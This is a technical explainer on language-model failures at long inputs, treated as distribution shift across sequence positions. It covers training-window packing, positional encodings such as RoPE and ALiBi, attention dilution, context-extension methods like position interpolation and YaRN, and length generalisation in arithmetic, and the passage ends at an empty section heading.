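# Language model generalisation failures as distribution shift across sequence positions

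## What changes from one position in a sequence to the next

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start, and its prefix is all the tokens before it. Training data contains fewer examples of later positions, because few documents are as long as ten thousand tokens. Predictions at later positions are also based on more text, since the prefix is only a few words near the start of a document but can be pages long further in.

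Language models fail in several ways that seem unrelated. Their performance collapses on inputs longer than any in their training data, they neglect material in the middle of long inputs, and mistakes early in a long output lead to more mistakes. One hypothesis attributes all of these failures to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it processes in use. In this case, the data differ by position in the sequence. But the network's architecture and optimisation procedure explain part of the same evidence, and in some cases may explain most of it.

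### Training windows and how documents fill them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a whole sequence in one pass. A causal mask stops each position from using tokens to its right, so a pass over L tokens yields L predictions, with (L+1)/2 tokens of context on average, as Press, Smith and Lewis note in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021). In training, the context for each prediction is the true text, which is called teacher forcing, but in use it soon includes the model's own output.

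The training window is the longest sequence the model processes at once in training, and developers keep it short for most of the run to limit cost. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 23.8 trillion tokens in windows of 16K, then 850 billion at 32K and 100 billion at 512K. Before post-training (the later stages, which use demonstrations, preferences or rewards), under 4% of the tokens therefore came from windows with positions beyond 16K, and about 0.4% from windows with positions beyond 32K.

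Documents vary in length, so the usual way to fill fixed-length training windows is to join the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result after every L tokens. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a window of 8. The cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24 of the joined text and break the three longest documents. The first two tokens of the 7-token document end one window, and its third token starts the next at position 1 with nothing before it. The paper's alternative, Best-fit Packing, splits only documents longer than the window (14 becomes 8 and 6) and then combines whole pieces into windows of 8, 7, 6+2 and 5+3 tokens. It also uses four windows but breaks only one document.

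The harm from truncating a training document depends on what the cut removes. Ding and colleagues show this for an artificial source in which the first symbol is a fair coin flip and every later symbol copies it with a fixed probability above one half. A model trained on sequences without the first symbol predicts worse at every position than one trained on whole sequences, even with unlimited data. The gap shrinks towards zero at later positions, quickly if later symbols nearly always match the first and slowly if they match it only slightly more than half the time. In pretraining runs of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, packing documents without unnecessary cuts raised scores by a relative 4.7% on reading comprehension and 16.8% on tests of following the context. Both arms used the same window length, so the gain came from what the windows contained.

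What "position" means also depends on how documents are packed. If the count runs through the whole window, every index from 1 to L occurs equally often regardless of document length, but the prefix of a late index may include unrelated text. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes chunks that contain both Wikipedia and GitHub text. Beam's developers restart the count at each document boundary and mask attention so that each token can attend only to its own document. This removes unrelated text from the prefix, but it also makes late positions as rare as long documents. In Ding and colleagues' corpora, most documents have fewer than 2,048 tokens.

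### How position enters the computation

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. It gives each token three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and an earlier token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change their scores, so a position encoding has to supply the order.

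Absolute encodings add a vector to each token according to its index. Learned encodings have a separately trained vector for each index, so a model with a window of L has no vector for position L+1. Sinusoidal encodings compute the vector from sine and cosine waves, so they exist for every index. This raised hopes that they would work on longer inputs, and Press and colleagues found that they worked for a few dozen tokens beyond the training length.

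Relative encodings work on the number of tokens between the token that is being processed and the earlier one it draws on. ALiBi (attention with linear biases), the method that Press and colleagues proposed, takes a penalty off each score in proportion to this relative distance:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope m is a constant that differs between attention heads, the units that run in parallel within a layer. RoPE, or rotary position encoding, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, and is something of a hybrid. It splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's index. Write $R_a$ for a rotation by the angle a and θ for the angle per step. Then

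$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)^\top (R_{j\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k$$

and the two indices survive only as their difference. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, sums up the families this way: absolute methods give tokens coordinates, relative methods represent distances between pairs, and RoPE writes position into a phase of rotation. RoPE is now the default, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026).

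Some models use no positional encoding, a design called NoPE. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) cites several earlier demonstrations that causal transformers can infer order without one. The causal mask provides information about order, since the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Beam uses RoPE in layers that attend back 512 tokens and no positional encoding in layers that attend over the whole context.

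The position encoding determines what can be unfamiliar to the model. With learned vectors, position 20,000 is a new input for a model whose window ended at 16K. With RoPE, the rotation between a token and one ten places back is the same at position 20,000 as at position 50. Only distances longer than the window are new, though distances close to its full length are also scarce within it, because few pairs of tokens lie that far apart. Beam's local layers only handle distances within their reach, both in training and in use. Its design still depends explicitly on absolute position in one way, because it multiplies attention scores by $(1 + p/2048)^{0.1}$, where p is the position. This factor is about 1.25 at 16K and 1.74 at 512K.

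### Loss at a single position

Per-position loss is the average prediction error at one position over many sequences:

$$l(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) defines length generalisation using position-wise perplexity, the exponential of the loss at each position. The definition starts from the position inside the training window where perplexity is lowest. The model generalises to length T if perplexity at every later position up to T is no higher than at that position.

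Loss normally falls along a sequence, because later tokens have more context. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) states that an ideal predictor's loss at a given context length equals the conditional entropy of the next token, and no predictor can do better on average. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that this entropy keeps falling out to at least about 10,000 characters in many kinds of English text. Claude Shannon, who estimated it from a guessing game with human subjects, had thought it levelled off near 100 characters. A difference in loss between two positions is therefore not enough to show a failure. A failure is loss above the best achievable at that position. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's definition is lenient by this standard, because a loss curve that goes flat at the edge of the window satisfies it even while the entropy continues to fall.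 The exact entropy is also unknown, and a good model's loss gives only an upper bound on it.

The text also changes with position. Genzel and Charniak proposed in 2002 that the entropy per word, given everything before it, stays roughly constant through a document. Their evidence, according to *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023), was that words become harder to predict from their immediate neighbours as a document goes on, so the longer context would have to make up the difference. If they are right, even a good model could have a flat loss curve on whole documents.

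Comparisons of loss across positions can control for how hard the text is at each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) introduced a simple score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages over windows of positions (40 to 60 for the early one) and keeps only documents long enough to fill the whole range, so that the same texts supply every position. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses a corpus whose preprocessing rolls each sequence by a random amount, which makes all positions about equally hard for the same amount of context. Any slope left in the loss curve then measures how much the distant tokens contribute. A flat stretch is ambiguous because the extra context may have held nothing useful, or the model may have failed to use it.

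### Separating the kinds of mismatch

Training and use can differ at a given position in four ways. The position may never have occurred in training, or it may have occurred only rarely. It may have followed different prefixes, such as text from the training data instead of the model's own output. The model may also have had a different task at that position, as when every training example puts the question last and a user puts it first.

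Some algebra isolates the part that comes from frequency. Let p(t) and q(t) be the shares of training and test tokens at position t, and let $l_p(t)$ and $l_q(t)$ be the expected losses of the same finished model there, on training text and on test text. The average losses are $R_p = \sum p(t)\,l_p(t)$ and $R_q = \sum q(t)\,l_q(t)$. Subtract one from the other, add and take away $\sum q(t)\,l_p(t)$, and the gap becomes

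$$R_q - R_p = \sum_t \big(q(t)-p(t)\big)\,l_p(t) + \sum_t q(t)\,\big(l_q(t)-l_p(t)\big)$$

The sum over $q(t)-p(t)$ is the effect of some positions occurring more often than before. The sum over $l_q(t)-l_p(t)$ is the combined effect of changes in the prefixes and the task at each fixed position, which the decomposition cannot separate.

Two bands of positions are enough for an example, with prefixes as the only thing that changes inside a band.

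| Band | Share in training | Share in test | Loss on training text | Loss on test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Late | 10% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Average loss is 2.1 in training and 2.8 in the test, a gap of 0.7. The shift in frequency from early to late prefixes accounts for (−0.4 × 2.0) + (0.4 × 3.0) = 0.4 of the gap, and the higher loss on unfamiliar late prefixes accounts for the other 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

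The split depends on the order of the steps. If the frequency sum uses the test losses and the other sum uses the training shares, the same gap divides into 0.64 and 0.06, because 0.24 of it arises only when late tokens are both more common and harder. The calculation also takes the late training loss of 3.0 as given. That loss may be high because late tokens in this text are hard, or because the model had few of them to learn from, and the cause can be determined only by comparing the loss with the floor.

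The example also has loss rising with position, whereas it normally falls. Suppose the training losses are swapped, so that early tokens have a loss of 3.0 and late ones 2.0, and the strange prefixes still add 0.6 to the late loss. The overall average loss then improves from 2.9 to 2.8, even though late predictions have become worse on average.

Where p(t) is zero, training provides no estimate of $l_p(t)$, and the division into two parts cannot be applied. The network's output at such a position depends on how its architecture extends what it learned at other positions. For instance, some deep networks tend towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs.

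### Position among the shifts that NLP research studies

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have a general vocabulary for such mismatches. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments and sorted them along five axes: the motive for the study, the type of generalisation, the kind of shift, its source, and its locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the shift occurs. They mention length under the sources of shift, as an example of a property by which experimenters can split data into training and test sets, but do not include it among their six types of generalisation.

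Distribution shifts can be classified by whether the change is in the distribution of inputs, p(x), or the distribution of correct outputs given an input, p(y|x). A change in only p(x) is a covariate shift, a change in only p(y|x) is a label shift, and a change in both is a full shift. Here, the input is a prefix together with its position, and the output is the next token. Positions that are new, rare or paired with unusual prefixes are then covariate shifts, as long as the correct continuation of a given prefix stays the same. A change of task can be a label shift, but if the prompt states the task, the difference is in the input.

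Hupkes and colleagues have a further category, assumed shift, for studies that assume a mismatch without checking the training data. Much of the work on position could fall into this category, because the developers of most large models do not publish how long their training documents were or how they packed them. Outsiders then have to infer the distribution over positions from common practice elsewhere.

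### Three tests

The simplest experiment is to move the same content to another position. In the "needle in a haystack" task used in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), four six-digit numbers are inserted at various depths of a long text. The model is asked for them at the end and succeeds if it returns at least two. The numbers are equally hard wherever they appear, so a score that changes with depth shows that location matters. The test doesn't show why, because moving a number changes its index, its distance from the question and its neighbours all at once. A built-in bias towards recent tokens, such as ALiBi's penalty, could also produce the same pattern in a model whose training had covered all positions evenly.

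Another test lengthens the input while holding the task fixed. An and colleagues add 128 tokens at a time, with 500 trials at each length, until the model fails. The last length it passes is its effective context length, which is often well below the training window. This test finds the length at which the model fails but leaves the cause unclear, because a longer input brings new indices, longer distances, more irrelevant text and more tokens to share the softmax weight.

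Averages over a lengthened input can also mislead. Press and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on windows of 512 tokens. With sinusoidal encodings, perplexity rose from 9.71 at that length to 37.05 at twice the length and 105.42 at four times. With ALiBi, it improved from 9.79 to 9.30 at twice the length, as if the model were using the extra context. But predictions near the start of a window have little context, a problem they call the early token curse, and longer windows mean fewer such predictions. In a follow-up with smaller models on Wikipedia text, they slid the window forward one token at a time, so that each prediction had as much context as the window allowed. ALiBi's gain vanished, with a perplexity of 17.98 at 512 tokens and 18.3 at 3,072, while the sinusoidal model's perplexity still rose from 18.35 at 512 tokens to 204 at 1,024. So ALiBi's apparent gain came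 mostly from a change in the mix of positions, but the sinusoidal model did predict much worse beyond its training length.

The third test changes the training distribution over positions and keeps the architecture fixed. An and colleagues pretrained two models from scratch on the same corpus, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. Recurrent models carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and this state is normally set to zero at the start of each training sequence. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead started it from the final state of another sequence. After 500 further training steps, about 0.1% of the pretraining budget, models with a 2K training window still performed well at 128K.

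That is the strongest evidence of the three for a training mismatch, because a failure that goes away under different training cannot be a necessary consequence of the architecture. It still does not identify the cause. Doubling the window also truncates fewer documents and introduces longer prefixes and longer distances, and a remedy may compensate for a design weakness unrelated to how the failure arose. The comparison also needs a control that receives the same amount of further training without the change, because the extra steps alone could explain the improvement.

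## Copying from a fixed distance: positions never seen in training

The easiest mismatch to create is a position that never occurs in training, because an experimenter only has to keep the training sequences short. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, did this with a task in which only position matters. Each sequence consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model has to output the token K places before the last one, so random guessing is right 5% of the time. They trained a single attention head with a linear output layer on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48.

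With K = 1, a head with RoPE had an accuracy of 1.00 at length 12 and 0.83 at length 48. A head with learned absolute vectors also reached 1.00 at the training lengths, but fell to about 0.07 on longer sequences, barely above chance.

The gap persisted in a larger model. Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to copy the token three places back at every position, again on sequences of at most 16 tokens. With RoPE, its accuracy was still 1.00 at length 48. With learned absolute vectors, accuracy fell to 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48. The first 16 positions make up 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 of those sequences, so the model copied correctly at the positions it had trained on and performed near chance at the rest.

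### Why unused position vectors stay untrained

Let $x_t$ be the embedding of the token at position t and $p_t$ the learned vector for that position. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score between the last token, at position n, and an earlier one is

$$\text{score}(n,t) = (x_n+p_n)^\top W\,(x_t+p_t)$$

where W combines the query and key matrices. The longest training sequence has 16 tokens, so the computation only ever uses $p_1$ to $p_{16}$. Changing $p_{17}$ would leave the training loss exactly as it was, which means that the derivative of the loss with respect to $p_{17}$ is zero at every step. Only weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, can still move it. The vector therefore stays at its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, and in both cases it contains no information about K.

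In a test sequence longer than 16 + K tokens, the last token and the target both have untrained position vectors, so nothing the head has learned about position favours the target over any other token at an untrained position.

Measurements in the trained heads agree with this. Without weight decay, the average length of the vectors was 8.18 inside the training range and 8.08 outside it. With mild decay, it was 3.83 inside and 0.20 outside. In both cases, accuracy on long sequences was 8% to 10%, and the heads attended to a roughly fixed position within the first 16, regardless of where the target was. Singh and colleagues tried to repair the finished models by stretching the table of vectors over the longer range, reusing the last trained vector and rescaling the indices, but accuracy stayed at 5% to 6%.

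### Why RoPE scores carry over to new positions

That RoPE scores depend only on relative distance follows from how rotations combine. Let q be the last token's query and k an earlier token's key, both before rotation, and let $R_t$ be the rotation at position t. Their score is

$$(R_n q)^\top (R_t k) = q^\top R_n^\top R_t\, k$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it. In each pair of coordinates, $R_t$ therefore turns the key forward by t steps and $R_n^\top$ turns it back by n steps, which leaves a single rotation by t − n steps:

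$$R_n^\top R_t = R_{t-n}$$

So a given token K places back gets the same score in a sequence of 48 tokens as in one of 12, whatever weights training produced.

But the longer sequence also contains distances from 16 to 47, which never occurred in training, and the proof doesn't limit the scores at those distances. The reason they cause no trouble lies in the solution that training found. Averaged over tokens, the score at distance D is a weighted sum of cosines, one for each pair of coordinates. In the trained heads with K = 2 or 3, the average query points in nearly the same direction as the average key rotated by K steps. The sum is then close to

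$$\rho^2 \sum_i w_i \cos\big((D-K)\,\theta_i\big)$$

where ρ² and the weights $w_i$ are positive. Every cosine equals 1 at D = K and none can exceed 1, so no new distance can have a higher average score than the target. In the experiments the head's average attention peaked at exactly the right distance for every length and random seed.

A control experiment shows that this outcome depends on more than the encoding. Singh and colleagues kept RoPE, so the proof still applies, but replaced the softmax with the raw scores divided by the sequence length. With K = 2, this head's accuracy was 0.96 at length 16 but 0.07 at length 48, where the softmax head's was still 1.00. Training constrains the scores at only 16 distances, and 32 pairs of coordinates can fit those scores in many ways that differ at every other distance. A relative encoding replaces unseen positions with unseen distances, and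 a model can fail on those too.

Some failures come from the encoding's form. ALiBi scores also depend only on distance. A head with ALiBi had an accuracy of about 0.97 with K = 1 but only 0.11 to 0.13 with K = 2, because a penalty that grows with distance always favours the nearest token.

### Attention dilution

The RoPE head with K = 1 lost accuracy on longer sequences even though it attended most to the right token. Softmax explains this. If the target's score is $s_*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the target's weight is

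$$a(L) = \frac{e^{s_*}}{e^{s_*}+\sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *} e^{s_j-s_*}}$$

The sum has L − 1 terms, each giving another token's weight relative to the target's. If r is their average, then

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,r}$$

So if r stays constant, the target's weight declines with every token added. For K = 2, the weights that Singh and colleagues measured fit $1/(1.06+0.0067(L-1))$ (the constant isn't exactly 1 because r changes a little with length). This gives 0.86 at length 16 and 0.73 at length 48, which is still enough for perfect accuracy. For K = 1, the fit is $1/(0.82+0.0220(L-1))$, and the weight falls to 0.54 at length 48, where accuracy was 0.83. If the K = 2 formula held at 1,000 tokens, the target's weight would be about 0.13, but this extrapolates to about twenty times the longest sequence tested.

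Dilution is an alternative to the distribution-shift explanation, because softmax must spread its weight over more tokens even if every distance appeared in training. The two explanations are hard to separate completely because r depends on training as well as architecture. In single runs with K = 2, the fitted rate fell from 0.0070 to 0.0021 when the training lengths went up to 32, and to 0.0004 when the head was twice as wide.

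### Unseen angles in large RoPE models

Large models with RoPE fail much more abruptly. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with a 2,048-token window, had a perplexity on books of 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. The model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence was at position 2,900, although distances of 100 tokens are common in training. Dilution is unlikely to be the main cause, because with a constant r below 1, doubling the length can at most halve the target's weight.

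The other suspect is the rotation angles. With 128 dimensions per head, RoPE has 64 pairs of coordinates, and pair i (counted from 0) turns by $\theta_i = 10000^{-2i/128}$ radians per token. The fastest pair needs about 6 tokens for a full turn. The slowest needs

$$2\pi \times 10000^{126/128} \approx 54{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

In a window of 4,096 tokens, the pair turns by only about 27 degrees. At a distance of 16,384 tokens it turns by 108 degrees, and training has not constrained the model's behaviour at angles between 27 and 108 degrees. Many pairs have angles that training does not cover. According to *CoPE* (2026), 29 of the 64 pairs in Llama-3-8B never complete a turn within its original window of 8,192 tokens.

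Chen and colleagues illustrate how distances never seen in training could ruin attention. They fitted a sum of RoPE's 64 waves to random points within a range of 2,048 tokens. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the range but went above 8,000 outside it. A few scores of that size would take all of the softmax weight, leaving none for nearby tokens that should receive some. The example shows that such scores are possible, but it doesn't show that LLaMA produces them. A fit that penalised large coefficients did not produce such extreme values.

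Unseen angles are also not always harmful. In the copying experiment, the head had 64 dimensions and the longest training sequence had 16 tokens. By the same formula, 28 of the head's 32 pairs of dimensions never completed a turn in training, yet the head worked at three times the maximum training length.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that queries and keys in Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B form two tight clusters that point in roughly opposite directions, so most attention scores are negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its score is near zero and higher than most others. This makes the token an attention sink, where a head can put its weight when no other token is relevant. On inputs longer than the training window, the extra rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap. Irrelevant tokens then get high scores, and the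 sink stops absorbing the weight.

The average alignment between queries and keys fell with length and began to rise only past the training length, which was 2K for OLMo and 8K for the other two. This timing is good evidence for a training mismatch, because a fixed weakness of RoPE would not be expected to appear at each model's own training length. Wertheimer and colleagues also trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters in which only some coordinates rotate, each fast enough to cover its full range of angles within the training window. These models worked on longer inputs without further training.

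### Position interpolation and YaRN

If unseen angles cause the collapse, bringing the angles back into the trained range should prevent it. Chen and colleagues' position interpolation multiplies every index by L/L′, where L is the original window and L′ the new one. When a window of 2,048 grows to 8,192, position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The model has never processed quarter steps, but they lie between angles it was trained on, where the waves are smooth.

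Without any further training, interpolation brought LLaMA 7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning it was 6.95, better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048. As a control, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 8,192-token sequences for 10,000 steps with the indices unchanged. Its perplexity at that length was 7.69, and its effective context length had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the gain from interpolation, and adding the missing positions to the training data can be a slow remedy.

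Interpolation slows all pairs equally, including the fast ones that distinguish neighbouring tokens. These have already passed through every angle in training and need no repair. YaRN, by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treats each pair according to the number of turns it makes within the original window. If s = L′/L, the new speed is

$$\theta' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta}{s} + \gamma\,\theta$$

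For Llama models, γ is 0 for pairs that make less than one turn, 1 for pairs that make more than 32, and rises linearly in between. So when the window grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the slowest pair turns 27 degrees over the new window instead of 108, and the fastest pairs keep turning at their original speed.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, which is about 1.63 for a sixteenfold extension ($s = 16$). This widens the differences between scores, which concentrates the softmax weight and counteracts dilution. Beam's position-dependent factor has the same effect. Peng and colleagues chose the formula because it gave the lowest perplexity. They extended Llama 2 models to 128K tokens by fine-tuning on sequences of only 64K, using less than 0.1% as much data as in pretraining.

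A model can have low perplexity without using the added context. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared YaRN without fine-tuning to cutting the input to the original window. Up to twice the training length, the two gave similar results. Perplexity stayed flat, but the model could not retrieve information far from the question. They attribute this to attention heads that match tokens by content, which rely mainly on the slow pairs. YaRN slows these pairs further to keep their angles within the range seen in training, but each angle then corresponds to a different distance, which they argue shifts the heads' attention at long distances.

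Gelberg and colleagues remove the position encoding after pretraining and then briefly train the model at its original length. In one run, they trained a model for 14,000 steps with RoPE and 2,000 without it. Models trained this way retrieved information at twice the training length without any training on long sequences. This supports the explanation that unseen angles cause the failure, because a model without position encodings has no unseen angles.

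*Jet-Long* (2026) lists unseen angles and attention dilution as separate causes of failure in models with RoPE. Developers of such models usually combine training on longer sequences with slower rotation. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that many models use YaRN. Other developers increase the base from 10,000, which slows every pair except the fastest, and *LeRoPE* (2026) notes that recent open models have adopted this at scale. Beam avoids unseen angles in its long-range layers by leaving out position encodings there.

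Slower rotation has its own limit. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) points out that slowly rotating pairs keep scores stable over long distances but hardly distinguish one token from the next. From this it derives, under certain conditions, a maximum length beyond which a given margin between scores cannot guarantee both stability and the ability to tell tokens apart. This limit comes from the encoding, so it would remain even if training covered every distance.

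### Moving text within the window

Models with absolute encodings can also fail at positions that occur in training. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) numbered the tokens of a sentence k+1, k+2 and so on, with only special tokens before them. The distances between the sentence's tokens stay the same, and every position vector has been trained. But late positions with no preceding text are unusual, because in pretraining a sentence that starts at position 101 normally has 100 tokens before it.

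Shifting the starting position sharply reduced the ability of GPT-2, OPT and BART to prefer grammatical sentences over their ungrammatical counterparts, but affected RoBERTa less. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity at the usual starting position. On six other tasks, OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters mostly did worse when shifted, although they did best on many individual prompts at a different starting position. Larger models were more sensitive to the shift. Performance also dropped when Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models at one shift and tested them at another.

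Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, found an extreme case in small transformers that add two numbers modulo 97 from text. The models used learned absolute position vectors and were trained on sums in a single simple format. Their accuracy was 99% when the sum started at position 0, but about 1%, the level of chance, when filler text pushed it to position 8 or later. The filler was also new to these models, so this result alone does not isolate the effect of position. Yudin also trained models on sums that started anywhere from position 10 to 70. Their accuracy was 97% at position 16 and 98% at position 64, but only 8% at position 8 and 6% at position 0. Filler comes before the sum at both 8 and 16, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. Because these models failed at positions earlier than those used in training, the cause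 was unfamiliar positions rather than length.

Pretrained language models can be much less sensitive to where text falls in the window. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data and a window of 2,048 tokens. Izzo counted which tokens followed strings of up to 64 tokens in the data, with separate counts for strings that began at the start of a training window, one token later and 1,024 tokens later. The models' predictions fitted all three sets of counts almost equally well, at every model size and throughout training, so what they had learned about a string was not tied to its position.

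RoPE, which Pythia uses, accounts for part of this, but the training data also matters. When Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on just two batches, its predictions fitted the strings at the start of the windows but were much worse when the strings were offset by one token. Ordinary pretraining cuts text at arbitrary points, so similar phrases appear throughout the window after different prefixes. Izzo's result doesn't contradict that of Sinha and colleagues, who used models with absolute encodings and moved sentences to late positions without the usual text before them.

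### Training on randomised positions

If unseen positions cause the failure, training on short sequences should be enough to prevent it, as long as their position indices cover the range used in testing. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this on 15 algorithmic tasks in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023). For each training sequence of n tokens, they drew n different numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and used them as the position indices. A sequence of four tokens might have positions 31, 408, 1,112 and 1,950. Training sequences had at most 40 tokens, and test sequences had 41 to 500.

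Test accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points across all tasks and encodings. The table shows percentage accuracy with normal and randomised indices for three encodings, including relative encoding, an older method based on distances. Chance accuracy is 20% for bucket sort and 50% for the other tasks.

| Task | Relative | RoPE | Learned absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 58.3 → 95.1 | 51.9 → 69.9 | 50.7 → 52.9 |
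| Duplicate a string | 51.7 → 75.1 | 50.9 → 68.9 | 50.8 → 53.0 |
| Find a missing duplicate | 54.0 → 100.0 | 56.5 → 88.7 | 51.0 → 52.7 |
| Bucket sort | 91.9 → 100.0 | 30.6 → 99.6 | 25.9 → 99.5 |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2 → 50.1 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 49.6 → 51.9 |

This is strong evidence for the coverage explanation, because neither the architecture nor the length of the training sequences changed. The weak results for learned vectors qualify that evidence. Ruoss and colleagues drew one set of indices per batch, averaging about 20 indices, so each of the 2,048 vectors was used in only about 1% of the training steps, and any particular pair of positions appeared together far less often. The vectors had now received some training, but the model had little data for learning how they relate to each other.

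Ruoss and colleagues have to choose the largest index in advance. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) avoid this by drawing fractional positions from a fixed range, 0 to 1,000 in most of their experiments. At test time the tokens are evenly spaced over the same range, however many there are. On a copying task with inputs twice as long as those in training, a model using Random Float Sampling with sinusoidal encodings was roughly 80% accurate. A model without position encodings was around 20% accurate on inputs only one and a half times as long as those in training.

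One of their checks isolates the effect of how positions are distributed. With RoPE and training positions drawn uniformly, accuracy on longer copying inputs was 83.7%. When they drew the training positions from a bell curve but kept the test positions evenly spaced, accuracy was zero. When they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve, it was 81.9%. The bell curve still produces positions near the ends of the range, but less often and further apart, so the model failed on an arrangement of positions that was rare in training, even though training had covered the whole range.

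The evidence for ordinary language is weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. On questions longer than the training window, the method raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and three showed none.

Some failures remain even when training covers the positions. Accuracy with Random Float Sampling still declines as inputs get longer, and Ruoss and colleagues name less concentrated attention as a separate cause of poor length generalisation. Accuracy on binary multiplication stayed near chance with every encoding they tried, so success on longer inputs also depends on the algorithm the task requires.

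## Arithmetic and other algorithms on longer inputs

In the copying task, the right token was always the same number of places back. In addition, the distances change with the length of the numbers. Take 347 + 285 = 632, written with the ones digits first so that a model can carry from left to right:

743+582=236

Each character is one token, so the positions run from 1 to 11. After the 2 at position 9, the next digit depends on the tens digits, the 4 at position 2 and the 8 at position 6, which are 7 and 3 places back. It also depends on the carry from the ones column, which follows from the digits 7, 5 and 2 in that column. For two n-digit numbers, the matching digits are 2n + 1 and n places back. These distances are 21 and 10 places for 10-digit numbers, and 201 and 100 places for 100-digit numbers.

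Many rules fit short sums. If training covers sums of up to ten digits, a model could learn, for each length, how far back to look for the digit it needs from each number. It could instead count how many answer digits it has written and take the next digit of each number. Both rules get every training example right, so the training loss is the same for both, but the first doesn't specify how far back to look in eleven-digit sums.

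### Early results on addition

In early experiments, models often failed on longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers. None could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60 digits, but past a certain point more data made little difference. In 2022, according to *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025), Anil and colleagues found that transformers failed on longer versions of certain reasoning tasks unless they used a scratchpad for intermediate steps. A year later, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that models without a position encoding did better on longer algorithmic problems than models with one.

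Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got much further with addition. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, and their best run was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. They reversed the digits, randomised the position indices and used FIRE, an encoding that adds a learned bias to each attention score based on the relative distance scaled by the current position. In their tests FIRE did better than no positional encoding, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the opposite.

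They also labelled the digits with index hints, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. After writing the letter b, the model can find the earlier b's and add the digits that follow them, however far back they are. Without hints, no encoding they tried extended to longer sums. When given 11-digit sums, models trained on 10-digit sums often added digits next to the correct ones, as would be expected if they had learned a rule tied to the distances in training.

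### Which tasks have a rule for every length

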